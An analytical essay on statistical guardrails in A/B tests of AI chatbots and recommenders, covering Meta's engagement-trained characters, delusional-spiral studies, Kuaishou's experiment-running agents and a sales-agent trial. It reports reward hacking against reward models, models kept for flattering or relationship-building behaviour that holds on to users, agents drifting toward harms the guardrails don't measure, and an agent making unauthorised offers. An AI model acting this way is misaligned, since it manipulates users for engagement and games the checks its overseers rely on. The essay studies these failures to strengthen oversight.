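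The winner's curse inflates the benefit that reviewers weigh against a harm. It also makes the harm look too small, because a harmful change can pass the guardrail only if its measured effect is, by chance, smaller than its true effect. In the earlier complaints example, with 200,000 users per group and a margin of 0.10 points, a change that truly raises complaints by 0.10 points passes 5% of the time. When it passes, the measured rise will average about 0.03 points, so the company will record about a third of the real harm.

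Shrinkage gives the company a better forecast of retention, but the company still launches the same model, and no correction of this kind removes that model's flattery.

### Fifteen generations of Meta's chat characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta released 15 versions of the underlying model between March 2024 and March 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to improve engagement. In each round, annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. It then trained the chat model to score well with the reward model and tested the updated chat model on random users for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

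The two primary measures were breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which a user engages. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who engaged at least once.

Depth can mislead because it averages only over users who engage at least once, and a new model can change who those users are. If 50 casual users send ten messages each and 50 heavy users send 100 each, the average is 55. If a new model drives away 20 of the casual users, the average among the rest rises to about 66, a gain of 20%, although nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall, so a team has to read the two metrics together.

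The reward model's win rate is how often it prefers the new model's reply to the old model's. Meta calculated it for messages from real users and for messages from internal testers:

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
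| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

If these changes lasted and compounded, they would have raised depth by roughly three quarters in about seven months. The true figure is probably lower because of the winner's curse.

The failure was version 12, which had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Users engaged about as often as before but less deeply, with a confidence interval for the change in depth from −5.6% to −0.2%. Meta attributes this to extremal Goodhart, with training having pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Meta then set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and decided to treat a wide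 gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning.

The evidence for the ceiling is weak. The paper says that later versions stayed below it, but its own figures show version 14 at 68.1%, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The gap between the two win rates fits the results better. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and three for version 11. But with only one failure to explain, either rule could fit by chance.

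Meta calls these limits guardrails, but they protect the engagement figures. Meta checked safety separately. Before release, every model had to pass automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. In live use, filters rejected unsafe messages, and people reviewed characters that users had reported. *CharacterFlywheel* describes no measure of user wellbeing that could stop a launch, so a model that passed the safety checks and then got lonely people to chat for twice as long would have counted as a success.

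Meta recognised the danger of training directly on users' reactions. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and Meta compared this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. After version 12 failed, Meta kept the models that predict such reactions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples. One of the two models it relied on predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes.

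### Engagement in delusional conversations

A user may continue a conversation because it is useful or because it has become compulsive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages using a set of 28 codes, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient or the user expressing suicidal thoughts. The researchers then estimated how many more messages followed each type of message in a conversation, adjusting for how far the conversation had already gone.

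On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Messages that gave the user's ideas grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

These are correlations. A declaration of love may keep somebody talking, but somebody already deeply involved is also more likely to declare love and to keep talking. All 19 people had come forward because of harm, so the study can't compare them with users who had romantic chats without being harmed. The model's labels also agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

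The finding still matters for engagement metrics, because a metric like depth counts the additional messages as a gain whatever their cause. It also gives heavy users more weight. Suppose most people send a chatbot 20 messages a week, but one in 1,000 is caught in a spiral and sends 1,000. If a new model doubles the number of people in spirals and changes nothing else, average messages per user rise by almost 5%. That is about the gain in depth that Meta reported for version 15. (Nothing suggests that version 15 had this effect, but the metric alone couldn't rule it out.)

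If the harmful messages do prolong conversations, training for engagement would produce more of them. Only an experiment could settle whether they do, but deliberately exposing people to such messages would be hard to justify. A company could get closer to an answer by reducing the messages for a random group of users and measuring both conversation length and wellbeing.

### Could A/B testing select for models that hold on to users?

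Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argues that chatbots could become optimised for engagement without anybody training them for it. Companies update their chatbots constantly, and an update meant to change one behaviour usually changes others as well. If a company keeps only the updates that improve retention, the process resembles evolution, with updates as mutations and retention as fitness. It also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of one for launching an update and zero for rejecting it.

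Some of the surviving updates will make the model more helpful, but that is difficult, and Paleka lists easier ways to retain users. The model could agree with users' misconceptions, suggest another question after answering the first, avoid saying "I don't know" so that users don't try a competitor, or encourage users to feel that they have a relationship with it.

Paleka says that A/B testing has low optimisation power because each proposed update yields only one bit of information, whether or not to launch it. In late 2025, he doubted that A/B testing had played a major part in shaping models' behaviour, but thought this might change after OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software.

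The caveat holds for launch decisions alone. A hundred of them provide at most 100 bits of information, whereas Han and colleagues' training run used on the order of a million prompts. But the caveat doesn't cover companies that also train on user data. At Meta, user behaviour shaped both the training examples and the launch decisions, so the A/B test was only the last of several steps that pushed the model in the same direction. Paleka proposes a separate evaluation of whether a model tries to keep its users by means other than helping them. This would be a useful guardrail because a model couldn't pass it simply by being popular.

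### How teams get past a guardrail

A team that wants to launch has a reason to optimise for passing the guardrail metrics. It can do this without being dishonest, because it can usually find a respectable argument for each choice that weakens a guardrail.

The easiest ways to get a harmful change past a guardrail are to set a loose margin and to test on too few users to detect the harm. Pre-registration helps with both, because the team records the metric, margin, type of test and number of users before the experiment, and nobody can change them after seeing the results. But a team can pre-register a bad plan, so someone outside the team has to check the margin and the statistical power.

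A team can also repeat a failed experiment. A change that worsens a guardrail by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Mudd and colleagues warn that a Bayesian estimate needs a further correction when a team tests one change repeatedly and uses only the runs that passed. The company can log every attempt and pool the data. But deciding what counts as the same change is difficult, because a team can adjust its model slightly between attempts and call each one a new experiment.

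Changing a definition is harder to notice. Suppose complaints rise from 1.00% to 1.15%, which exceeds a margin of 0.10 points. If the company adopts a narrower definition that counts half as many complaints, the same change becomes a rise from 0.50% to 0.575%, which is within the margin. The new definition treats both groups equally and may be more accurate. Moore and colleagues, for example, had good reason to use a stricter cut-off for messages about harm than for most others. Even with that cut-off, people confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that their model had flagged for violent thoughts.

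To prevent this, a company can adjust the margin whenever the definition changes and report the guardrail under both the old and new definitions for a few months. It can't keep the old definition forever, because how users and models express things changes.

Teams can also get around a failed guardrail by looking for subgroups of users who seem unharmed and launching to them. They will nearly always find some. If a harm is three standard errors above zero overall, and the team divides the users into 20 equal groups with the same true harm, about five of the groups will show no increase by chance. The company can require teams to name their subgroups in advance and confirm any exception with new data. A strict ban on unplanned analyses could hide a real harm to a group that nobody had thought of, so it makes more sense to let teams use these analyses to flag possible harm but not to override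 a failed guardrail.

The last method is to train the model on the harm classifier that will later judge it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful replies a day and the classifier detects 800. Training removes 90% of the harmful replies that the classifier can detect and none of the others:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies detected | 800 | 80 |
| Harmful replies missed | 200 | 200 |
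| Total | 1,000 | 280 |
| Share detected (recall) | 80% | 29% |

The training was worthwhile, because harm fell by 72%. But harm as measured by the classifier fell by 90%, and the classifier now misses most of the remaining harm. If the next version of the model causes twice as much of the harm that the classifier can't detect, the guardrail metric won't change.

Han and colleagues propose using their reward model both to train a chatbot to earn hearts and to block releases that would earn fewer. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the check would work on a version trained that way. Han and colleagues also recommend combining it with separate safety checks, which seems essential because the reward model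 sometimes gives a model a lower score for correctly refusing a request.

The usual remedy is a held-out judge, a second classifier that developers never use in training. But this judge can make the same mistakes as the first if both learned from similar examples. Meta's second preference model, built differently but trained on the same kind of data, also scored version 12 higher, in 66.8% of comparisons.

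Judges also go out of date. A reward model that Meta trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from mid-October with an accuracy of 50.3%, barely better than chance. Developers need new human labels each time they retrain the held-out judge to keep it useful. If they also use its scores to choose between candidate models, they are still optimising for it, though more slowly.

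Hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't necessarily help either. Meta removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages.

Rotated audits avoid some of these problems. Different people label a new random sample every month, and the company varies what they look for, so neither the team nor the model can adapt to one fixed test. This works well for common behaviours like flattery, but a monthly sample would contain too few cases of a rare harm to show a trend. Varying what people look for also makes months harder to compare, so part of the audit has to stay the same.

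### When AI agents run the experiments

At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, AI agents now do most of the work of proposing and testing changes to the recommender. According to *AgentX*, one agent suggests ideas, another writes the code, and a third runs the A/B test and recommends keeping the change, discarding it or extending the test. Another layer rewrites the agents' instructions based on past mistakes. People review the ideas and the launches.

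In three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went into live tests and ten qualified for full rollout. Human engineers' ideas succeeded about twice as often (5.1% compared with 2.7%), but each copy ran an average of 12 experiments at a time, while an engineer ran 1.5. Together, the successful changes to the main feed increased the time people spent in the app by 0.561%.

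The guardrails work in tiers. A severe deterioration blocks a change, while a moderate one sends it to human review, where it can still proceed if its gain is large enough. The system only monitors a third set of metrics. It also combines several business objectives into one score, so a fall in a single metric doesn't automatically block a change. The paper presents this as a way to avoid rejecting good changes because of noise. It doesn't give the thresholds or report how many of the 90 unsuccessful tests failed because of a guardrail.

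The agents also ran into Goodhart's law in one experiment, when they proposed promoting videos that people share, save or replay, as a sign of lasting value. The first test raised watch time by only 0.021%, and the evaluation agent judged the signal too noisy, probably because clickbait also gets shared and replayed. The second version added a "quality gate" and raised watch time by 0.071%. But in the published formula, this gate is a threshold on the same signal, so clickbait with a very high score would pass it and receive one of the largest boosts.

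Faster search lets more harmful changes past a fixed set of guardrails. Kuaishou's system went from running 15 experiments at once to 60 over the three weeks. Suppose a company completes that many every week, and one in ten would succeed on the primary metric but worsen a guardrail by its full margin. If each of those has a 5% chance of a false pass, about four harmful changes a year would get through at 15 experiments a week and about 16 at 60, even though the guardrails are just as strict.

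The company could keep the number at four by lowering the significance level from 5% to 1.25%. Each experiment would then need about 54% more users for the same power, and four times as many experiments would have to share the available users. Experiments already conflict at Kuaishou, where 65% of the rejected ideas failed because the setting they needed to change was in use elsewhere, usually in another experiment.

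Adding more users to an experiment won't reveal harms that no guardrail measures. AgentX records why each experiment failed, including any damage to guardrails, and consults these records before it proposes new ideas. This should reduce the number of harmful proposals, but over time the records also show the agents which changes the guardrails will reject. If a change increases app time by causing an unmeasured harm, nothing in the records will steer the agents away from it, and they will try more such changes as other options are ruled out, even if no agent intends to cause harm.

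AgentX has a stricter procedure for its offline research on new models. The agents must state in advance what they expect to see if an idea works for the reason they gave. In one case, a new component slightly improved prediction accuracy, but the system did not record the gain because the logs showed that the component had been almost inactive. After a one-line fix, the improvement was seven times as large. A company could apply the same rule to live experiments. If the agents predict that people will spend more time in the app because they find better videos, the agents should also have to name a result that would show people were staying for some other reason.

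## Which harms do short tests of average effects miss?

A guardrail can miss harm even when nobody is trying to get around it. A typical A/B test compares two averages over a week or two and relies on what users do in the product or say about it. It can therefore miss harm to a minority of users, harm that develops slowly, harm that users don't notice, and harm to people other than the users. A company can detect a rare harm by testing on more users, but this helps much less with these four kinds of harm.

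### When the average improves but some users get worse

Suppose 60% of users do well with the current version of a chatbot (for example, they solve the problem they came with) and 62% do well with a new one. The change may have helped 2% of users and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40% and harmed 38%. Both would produce the same data, because each user gets only one version.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how large the harmed share could be. Let p₀ be the share who do well under control and p₁ the share who do well under treatment. The share of users who would do well with the old version but badly with the new one lies between

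max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Anyone the change harms must belong both to the 60% who would do well with the old version and to the 38% who would do badly with the new one. The harmed share can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 38%, the size of the smaller group. A bigger experiment won't narrow this range, because the formula already treats p₀ and p₁ as known exactly.

The upper end is unlikely because it requires that everyone who does badly with the new version would have done well with the old one. If a user's two outcomes were unrelated, the harmed share would be 0.60 × 0.38, or about 23%. Someone who does well with one version is probably more likely to do well with the other, so the true share is probably lower. But the A/B test can't confirm this, and with 100 million users, even 5% would be five million people.

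Information about the users narrows the range. Suppose half of them are experienced and half are new. The share who do well rises from 90% to 96% among experienced users and falls from 30% to 28% among new users, so the overall figures are still 60% and 62%. At most 4% of experienced users can be worse off, because only 4% do badly with the new version. Among new users, the harmed share is between 2% and 30%. Averaging the ranges for the two groups gives 1% to 17%, so the company knows that the change harmed at least 1% of its users, which it couldn't have learned from the overall averages.

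### Why searching many subgroups misleads

Subgroup analysis can be harder than in the example, which has only two groups. A company that doesn't know who is at risk may compare dozens, by age, country, topic and so on, and some will look harmed by chance.

The same problem arises in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which tested whether talking to a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In one of its 30 decision tasks, about the price people would pay for coffee, the chatbot seemed to have this effect (p = 0.054). But if the chatbot had no effect in any task, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one p-value this low in the harmful direction. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

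A company can limit false alarms by naming a few groups in advance, such as teenagers or people who had discussed self-harm before the experiment. To look for groups it hasn't thought of, it can split the users at random, search one half for the groups that seem worst affected, and test only those groups on the other half. The search doesn't bias this test, but the test uses only half the data.

Estimates for small subgroups are also less precise. For a group that makes up 5% of users, the whole experiment would have to be 20 times larger to make the group's estimate as precise as the overall one is now. The people a change harms may also have nothing in common that the company records. Subgroup analysis then won't find them, and Kallus's range stays wide.

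### Harm that takes longer than the test

An effect measured in the first two weeks can fade if people use a feature mainly because it is new, which experimenters call a novelty effect. It can also grow if people need time to change their habits. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. When Pinterest tested badges, its daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In an experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

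The participants said that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half its final effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 28% of it will be present on the last day of a two-week test. Detecting an effect of that size would require about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

In the early 2010s, Google developed a way to measure slow changes in user behavior. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied "ads blindness", in which people who see poor ads on the search page learn to ignore ads. A short test of showing more ads can look profitable because users haven't learned to ignore them yet.

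To measure the learning, Google had to separate it from the immediate effect of the extra ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two methods. In the first, both groups get the same version after the experiment ends, so any remaining difference must come from what people experienced earlier. The second gives results while the experiment is running. Each day, Google showed the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally got the old one, and compared them with people who had been getting the new version for weeks. Both groups got the new version that day, so a difference in clicks had to come from learning.

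Google applied the second method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click gradually moved towards a new level because of the quality of the ads they had seen. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

A company could use the same design to test whether a chatbot makes people too trusting. After three months on different versions, both groups would get the same model for a week, and the company would compare how often each group accepted wrong answers. If the treatment group accepted more of them, the new version had made people check less. Google's researchers found changes to the user interface much harder to predict than changes to ads, so habits with a chatbot might not follow such neat curves.

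Some effects change direction over time. Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

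Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and that they seem more common because the examples are interesting enough to publish. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But many of the known exceptions involve content quality. Flattery may be another exception, since it is pleasant at first but may make the product less useful later.

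The participants were also discussing business outcomes such as retention and revenue. People can keep using a chatbot that makes them worse off, so the fact that retention effects rarely reverse is weak evidence that users' wellbeing is unharmed.

### Predicting a long-term effect from short-term outcomes

Few companies will wait a year for a result. They can instead try to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones, which statisticians call surrogates. Cancer researchers do this when they use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction:

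μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term outcomes, and X is what the company knew about the user before the experiment. The company uses older data to estimate how Y relates to S and X, predicts Y for each user in the new experiment, and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

In the simplest case, the prediction is a weighted sum. Suppose older data show that each additional point on a loneliness scale after two weeks is associated with 0.6 more points after a year, and each additional hour of daily chatbot use with 0.2 more points. A new version lowers two-week loneliness by 0.1 points but raises use by half an hour a day. The surrogate index then predicts a change in loneliness after a year of 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.04 points, an increase, although the two-week survey showed a decrease.

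The method needs two assumptions in addition to random assignment. Under the surrogacy assumption, the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes in S. Formally, with W for the version a user gets,

W ⊥ Y | S, X

which means that once we know S and X, knowing the version tells us nothing more about Y. Under the comparability assumption, the older data and the new experiment share the same relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as requirements that this relationship stay constant, in one case between the treatment and control groups and in the other between past and present.

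Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct measurement's. But surrogacy could fail, for example, when test scores stand in for later earnings, because smaller school classes may raise earnings by improving skills that the scores don't measure.

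Surrogacy is hard to defend for a chatbot. The company keeps the new version running after two weeks, so it continues to affect people in ways the early data can't reflect. If the chatbot starts to replace a user's friends in the fourth month, S won't reflect it. The weights may also be wrong. Lonely people may use chatbots more, in which case adding half an hour of use wouldn't make anyone lonelier and the prediction of +0.04 would be a false alarm. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, estimates from observational data sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

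Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning the weights from past experiments instead, but most companies have run too few long experiments to do this. Their participants also warn that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams try to improve the surrogate itself. For example, if activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, a team can raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without necessarily raising activity on day 60.

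### Harm that users don't notice or report

Even a long experiment will miss a harm if it relies on users to report it. Users who get a flattering answer can't compare it with the more honest one they might have got. Conlon and Schwardmann measured both how a chatbot affected people's decisions and what those people thought of the chatbot.

In March 2026, about 1,500 participants each completed ten of the 30 tasks, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, a baseline chatbot that imitated ChatGPT's style, or the same chatbot with an instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning. After chatting for about three minutes, participants made their decision and rated the conversation.

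The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. This gap should widen if a chatbot pushes people further the way they were already leaning. The gap was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the baseline chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the baseline chatbot to widen the gap.

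The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Compared with the baseline, it had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of the added sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the user's leaning | +15 percentage points |
| Gap between people who leaned in opposite directions | +0.18 standard deviations |
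| Usefulness rating (average 3.52 out of 5) | −0.07 points |
| Enjoyment rating (average 3.51 out of 5) | −0.03 points |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again (average 65%) | −1.5 percentage points |

The more sycophantic version of the chatbot had about 85% less effect on decisions, but its usefulness rating was only 2% lower. The rating did fall, so users weren't completely unaware of the difference. But if a company had tolerated a fall of up to 0.1 points in usefulness, this version would have passed a non-inferiority test, because the largest fall compatible with the data was about 0.095 points (0.067 + 1.645 × 0.017).

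A simultaneous model upgrade would have hidden this small fall. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2, and participants rated GPT-5.2 about 0.18 points more useful. If the two effects add up, replacing the baseline GPT-4o with the more sycophantic GPT-5.2 would have raised the usefulness rating by about 0.12 points, even though the more sycophantic GPT-5.2 didn't narrow the gap between people's decisions as the baseline GPT-4o did.

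It isn't clear how much of this was harm. In tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one gave the right answer less often. But no amount is the correct one to give a stranger, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily better in that task. The more sycophantic version also didn't widen the gap compared with no chatbot, so it mostly removed a benefit. Three-minute chats about set tasks are also weak evidence about people who spend weeks discussing a delusion.

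Other ratings can also be misleading. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Discussions were similar in length for all four, from 3.28 exchanges with the most sycophantic chatbot to 3.57 with the objective one. A guardrail on perceived respect would have counted against the objective version, and one on conversation length would probably have detected nothing.

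The best remedy is to measure decisions directly. A company could pay volunteers to complete tasks like these with the old and new versions while the A/B test runs. About 1,500 people were enough to detect the difference in the experiment above, partly because each made ten decisions.

Loneliness and dependence are harder to study this way because they develop more slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised half of OpenAI's research with MIT, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other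 people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

According to the revised paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how much people used it.

The lack of significant differences between the conditions doesn't show that the chatbot was harmless. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study couldn't compare using it with not using it. The study was also too small to reliably detect small effects. With about 327 people in each mode, the smallest difference between two of the three modes that it could detect with 80% power was about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for baseline scores. A much smaller effect could still do a lot of harm if a chatbot has hundreds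 of millions of users.

A company can't randomly assign people to be heavy users of a chatbot, but it can randomise something that changes how much they use it, such as reminders to take a break. If the group with reminders uses the chatbot less and becomes less lonely, this is much better evidence that heavy use does harm than a correlation between use and loneliness. However, the reminders have to reduce use enough for any effect on loneliness to be detectable, and the time-limit prompts that TikTok tested on teenagers reduced daily use by only 1.4%.

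### Harm to other people

An A/B test normally assumes that the version one user sees doesn't affect another user's outcome, and Kallus's bounds rest on the same assumption. When it fails, which statisticians call interference, the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the change.

Suppose 2,000 people compete for 200 job interviews, and half use the same AI writing assistant. At first, 10% of both users and non-users get an interview. The company then gives a better version to 500 of its 1,000 users, and 60 of them (12%) get interviews. The other 1,500 applicants, including the 500 users in the control group, share the remaining 140 interviews, so the control group's rate falls to about 9.3%. The test shows a gain of about 2.7 percentage points, but about 0.7 points of that come from the control group's loss.

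If users kept the same advantage over everyone else after a full launch, 11.25% of them would get an interview. That is a gain of 1.25 points, less than half of what the test showed. The rate for non-users would drop to 8.75%, and the total number of interviews would stay the same. The company's experiment wouldn't measure the non-users' loss. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a similar limitation at Google, where experiments that randomise users can't measure how a change affects advertisers or publishers.

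A chatbot can also affect other people by changing how its user behaves. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one designed to avoid sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned participants to different chatbots, surveyed them weekly, and found that the effect described in its title emerged over time. Both findings rely on users' own reports, so we don't know how much their friends and partners noticed.

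If the people who affect each other all use the product, the company can randomise whole groups, such as workplaces or cities, so that most contact is between people with the same version. This reduces interference but makes the estimates less precise, because people in the same group resemble each other. With 200 users per workplace and a correlation of only 0.01 between colleagues' outcomes, the experiment needs about three times as many users to be as precise as one that randomises individuals.

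Tests that measure only users can miss harm to people who don't use the product. To detect it, a company could recruit pairs of partners or flatmates, randomise which chatbot one of them uses, and survey the other. It could also have reviewers check a sample of conversations about conflicts from both groups of an ordinary A/B test, and count how often the chatbot takes the user's side without considering the other person's. The second method is cheaper, but it measures only what the chatbot says, not how it affects people.

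### Do long tests delay useful improvements?

The main objection to longer tests is that they delay good changes as well as bad ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed 200 Netflix A/B tests, which had compared 1,098 new versions with controls, and predicted each version's 63-day result from its first 14 days. The predictions led to the same conclusion as the actual results about 95% of the time, and relying on them would never have led Netflix to launch a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

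The prediction identified only 65% of the versions that the 63-day results would have approved. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for this by running about 53% more tests, and that shortening tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more.

This is a strong argument for using short tests to decide how to recommend films, but a weaker one for using them to detect harm. Two months isn't long for a habit or a dependence to develop. The 63-day outcome is also an average that includes the first 14 days, so more than a fifth of the period being predicted was already in the data used to predict it. And the study measured outcomes that matter to Netflix, but not wellbeing.

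Still, longer tests can harm users by delaying improvements. OpenAI's October 2025 update reduced poor replies in conversations about suicide by 65%. If the company had tested it for six months first, most users in a crisis would have had the worse model during that time.

A company can avoid much of this delay by launching the new version to 99% of users and keeping a random 1% on the old one for several months as a holdout. With ten million users, comparing the holdout with everyone else is about as precise as an A/B test with 200,000 users in each group. If 5% of the holdout answers a survey, and many more users of the new version do, the company can detect a shift in wellbeing of about 0.035 standard deviations.

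Companies already use holdouts for commercial questions. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that large platforms keep a group of users out of all their experiments to measure the combined effect of many launches. Facebook has shown no ads to 0.5% of its users since 2013. A holdout of this kind would also help detect small harms that add up over many launches, because its baseline stays fixed, but it can't show which launch caused them.

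Holdouts require engineers to keep the old version running, and the people in the holdout miss out on any improvement. If the new version is clearly safer, the company should end the holdout early. Sigerson and colleagues found that at least seven platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or more, and participants agreed that even a few are worth running because they show whether the short-term predictions can be trusted.

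A holdout's more serious limitation is that it detects harm only after the company has exposed almost everyone to it. This is acceptable if the harm is mild and the company can undo the change, but not if a few weeks of exposure could contribute to a suicide. Reversing a launch also becomes harder once people are attached to the product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, for example, users demanded the old model back. A company that relies on a holdout should therefore decide before launch which results would make it withdraw the new version.

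## What have trials of AI systems with pre-set guardrails found?

Companies and medical researchers have published a few randomised trials that measured both the harms and benefits of deployed AI systems. In the trials described here, the results on the main measures of harm were mostly favourable. These results are reassuring only if the trials were large enough to detect a harm that matters and teams also publish the trials that go badly.

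*Selling in the Wild* comes closest to Spotify's design. It set a limit for every guardrail in its plan and counted a gain in sales as a success only if all the guardrails stayed within their limits.

### Six guardrails for a sales agent

The trial ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites: 60 online shops, 25 travel sites and 15 service businesses such as language schools. It tested Javo, a sales agent that the Israeli company AISO Boost made by training an open-weight model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Of 14.8 million visitors, 2.6 million got no agent, 5.6 million got Javo, and 5.7 million got an agent running on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The remaining 0.9 million, on 20 of the sites, could chat with human staff. Both AI agents had the same interface, tools and output filter.

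Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The guardrails came out as follows:

| Guardrail | Javo | Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% (no agent) | Rise of 0.5 points |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% (no agent) | Rise of 0.5 points |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no agent) | Rise of 0.05 |
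| Agent messages with unsupported claims | 0.15% | 0.56% (GPT-5.2) | 1.0% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 (GPT-5.2) | None allowed |
| Agent messages with pressure tactics, such as false scarcity | 0.01% | 0.05% (GPT-5.2) | 0.1% |

Returns, cancellations and complaints have non-inferiority margins. The other limits are absolute, because a site without an agent has no agent messages to audit. To check these limits, reviewers who didn't know which agent wrote the messages read 2,000 conversations from each AI agent, plus every conversation that automated monitors flagged or a visitor complained about.

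Javo passed all six guardrails. The GPT-5.2 agent made three unauthorised offers, so it would have failed if the same standard had applied to it.

### Could the complaint guardrail have failed?

The paper gives no confidence intervals for the guardrails, but the group sizes allow a rough check. At the reported rates, visitors with no agent made about 520 complaints and visitors with Javo about 1,010. The standard error of the difference is

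SE = √(0.00020/2,600,000 + 0.00018/5,600,000) ≈ 0.0000104

or about 0.010 complaints per 1,000 visitors. The margin of 0.05 is nearly five times as large. If Javo had really raised complaints by the full margin, a deterioration test at the 5% level would have raised an alarm more than 99% of the time. This check ignores differences between sites and people who complain twice, so the true standard error is probably larger, but there is plenty of room.

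The margin was loose. It allowed complaints to rise by 25%, from 0.20 to 0.25 per 1,000 visitors, and only 8% of visitors wrote to Javo. If all the additional complaints came from that 8%, their complaint rate could have risen by about 0.62 per 1,000, to about four times the average visitor's, without breaching the guardrail. Complaints didn't rise, so the loose margin didn't affect the result.

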